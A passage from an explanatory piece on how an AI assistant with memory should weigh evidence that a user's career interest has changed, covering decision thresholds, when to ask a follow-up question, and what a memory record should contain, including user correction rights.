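threshold for updating = 1 / (1 + 3) = 25 per cent

If there is a 31 per cent chance that the change is real, the assistant should update, even though most such updates will be wrong. It should not update if a missed change is less than 2.25 times as harmful as a false update, as would be the case for some other uses of the same rating.

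| What the assistant would do with a 6 | Cost of a missed change, if a false update costs 1 | Threshold | Decision at 31 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a few job leads | 3 | 25% | Act on the 6 |
| Give up a free evening each week for a course | 1 | 50% | Keep using the 4 |
| Tell her manager that she wants the post | 0.1 | 91% | Do nothing without asking her |

The assistant can therefore store the 31 per cent and compare it with the threshold for each action, rather than settle on one verdict for every purpose.

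Panel conditioning can raise the 15 per cent figure. If she has learned that high ratings bring job leads, her rating might jump 30 per cent of the time without any real change. The chance of a real change would then be only 18 per cent, too low even for sending job leads. If her firm has just created the senior post, the assistant might start from a 30 per cent chance of a real change instead of 10. With the original 15 per cent figure, the same jump would raise that chance to 63 per cent.

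The calculation counts a change as real even if the questions caused it. It helps the assistant judge whether her values have changed, but if the questions may be the cause, the assistant still needs to find out whether she endorses the change.

### When to ask first

Suppose a false update costs her 10 minutes and a missed change costs 30. Without asking, the assistant's best choice is to update, at an expected cost of 6.9 minutes. Now suppose she would say yes to a neutral follow-up question 80 per cent of the time if she had changed and 20 per cent of the time if she had not. A yes would raise the chance of a real change to 64 per cent, and a no would lower it to 10 per cent. The assistant would update after a yes and keep the 4 after a no:

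expected cost after asking = 0.69 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.31 × 0.2 × 30 ≈ 3.2 minutes

Asking saves 3.7 minutes and takes 2, so it is worthwhile. If both mistakes wasted half as much time, asking would save only about 1.8 minutes, and the assistant should update without asking.

But the follow-up question is another measurement, and a leading one can be nearly worthless. Suppose the assistant says, "You seem keener on promotion now. Is that right?" In Germany, Eggs and Jäckle found that 64 per cent of households did not object to a false reminder about their benefits. If our user accepted false suggestions that often, and true ones 95 per cent of the time, her yes would raise the probability that the change is real from 31 to only 40 per cent. The question would save about 2 minutes, no more than it takes. Eggs and Jäckle's figure comes from a factual question, so this is only an illustration.

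Asking for the rating again on the same day would help little, because she would remember the 6. It is better to wait a few weeks and ask an open question, such as "What would you like more of at work this autumn?", without mentioning the 6. The assistant should count this question among the times it has asked her about her career.

The assistant should always ask before doing something that affects other people or is hard to undo, however likely the change seems. It can often skip the question when a small, reversible step would be enough. For example, it might send the user two job leads and see whether she opens them, although reading them could also influence her.

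### What a record should hold

An entry for our user's career rating might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why the assistant keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | 4 out of 7, last given on 4 May | It can restore this value if the change proves false. |
| New value | 6 out of 7, with a 31 per cent chance of a real change | Different actions need different levels of confidence. |
| Dates | Answer given on 6 July; change possibly began in June; review in October | An answer can come well after the change, and some interests expire. |
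| Evidence | The exact question, her own words, the software version, and the job leads she had already received | Someone can check the conclusion later. |
| Times asked | Five earlier ratings and one open question; she also raised the subject twice herself | Repeated questions may have affected the answer. |
| Suspected cause | Her account: the new senior post. The assistant's guess: the post, or repeated questions | Neither is certain, so it keeps them separate. |
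| Corrections | None so far | Her corrections take priority over the assistant's guesses. |

TRANSMEM's records include most of the first four fields, but not the number of times the system has asked. Without that number, a reader can't judge how much the asking might have contributed. The count should include ratings, follow-up questions and requests to confirm a summary. It should separate out subjects she raised herself, since those are a better sign of what is already on her mind.

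The suspected cause needs the most careful wording. "Became ambitious when the senior post opened" sounds like a fact about her, and she might come to believe it after reading it in her profile. "Rating rose after the senior post opened; cause uncertain" is safer. The record should also include her own explanation, but people can overlook what influences them, so her explanation doesn't rule out that the assistant contributed to the change.

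*TRANSMEM* recommends that users be able to inspect, correct and delete what a system remembers about them. Our user should be able to reject the suspected cause while keeping the new value, restore the 4, or forbid the assistant to use the entry for certain decisions. If she deletes the entry, the assistant must also remove its information from any summaries. If she corrects it instead, the assistant should keep the date and a record of what it had shown her.

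Easy correction also makes it safer to follow a change early. If restoring the old value halves the harm from a false update, the threshold for sending job leads falls from 25 to 14 per cent. This works only if she notices the mistake, so the assistant should tell her when it starts acting on a new value.
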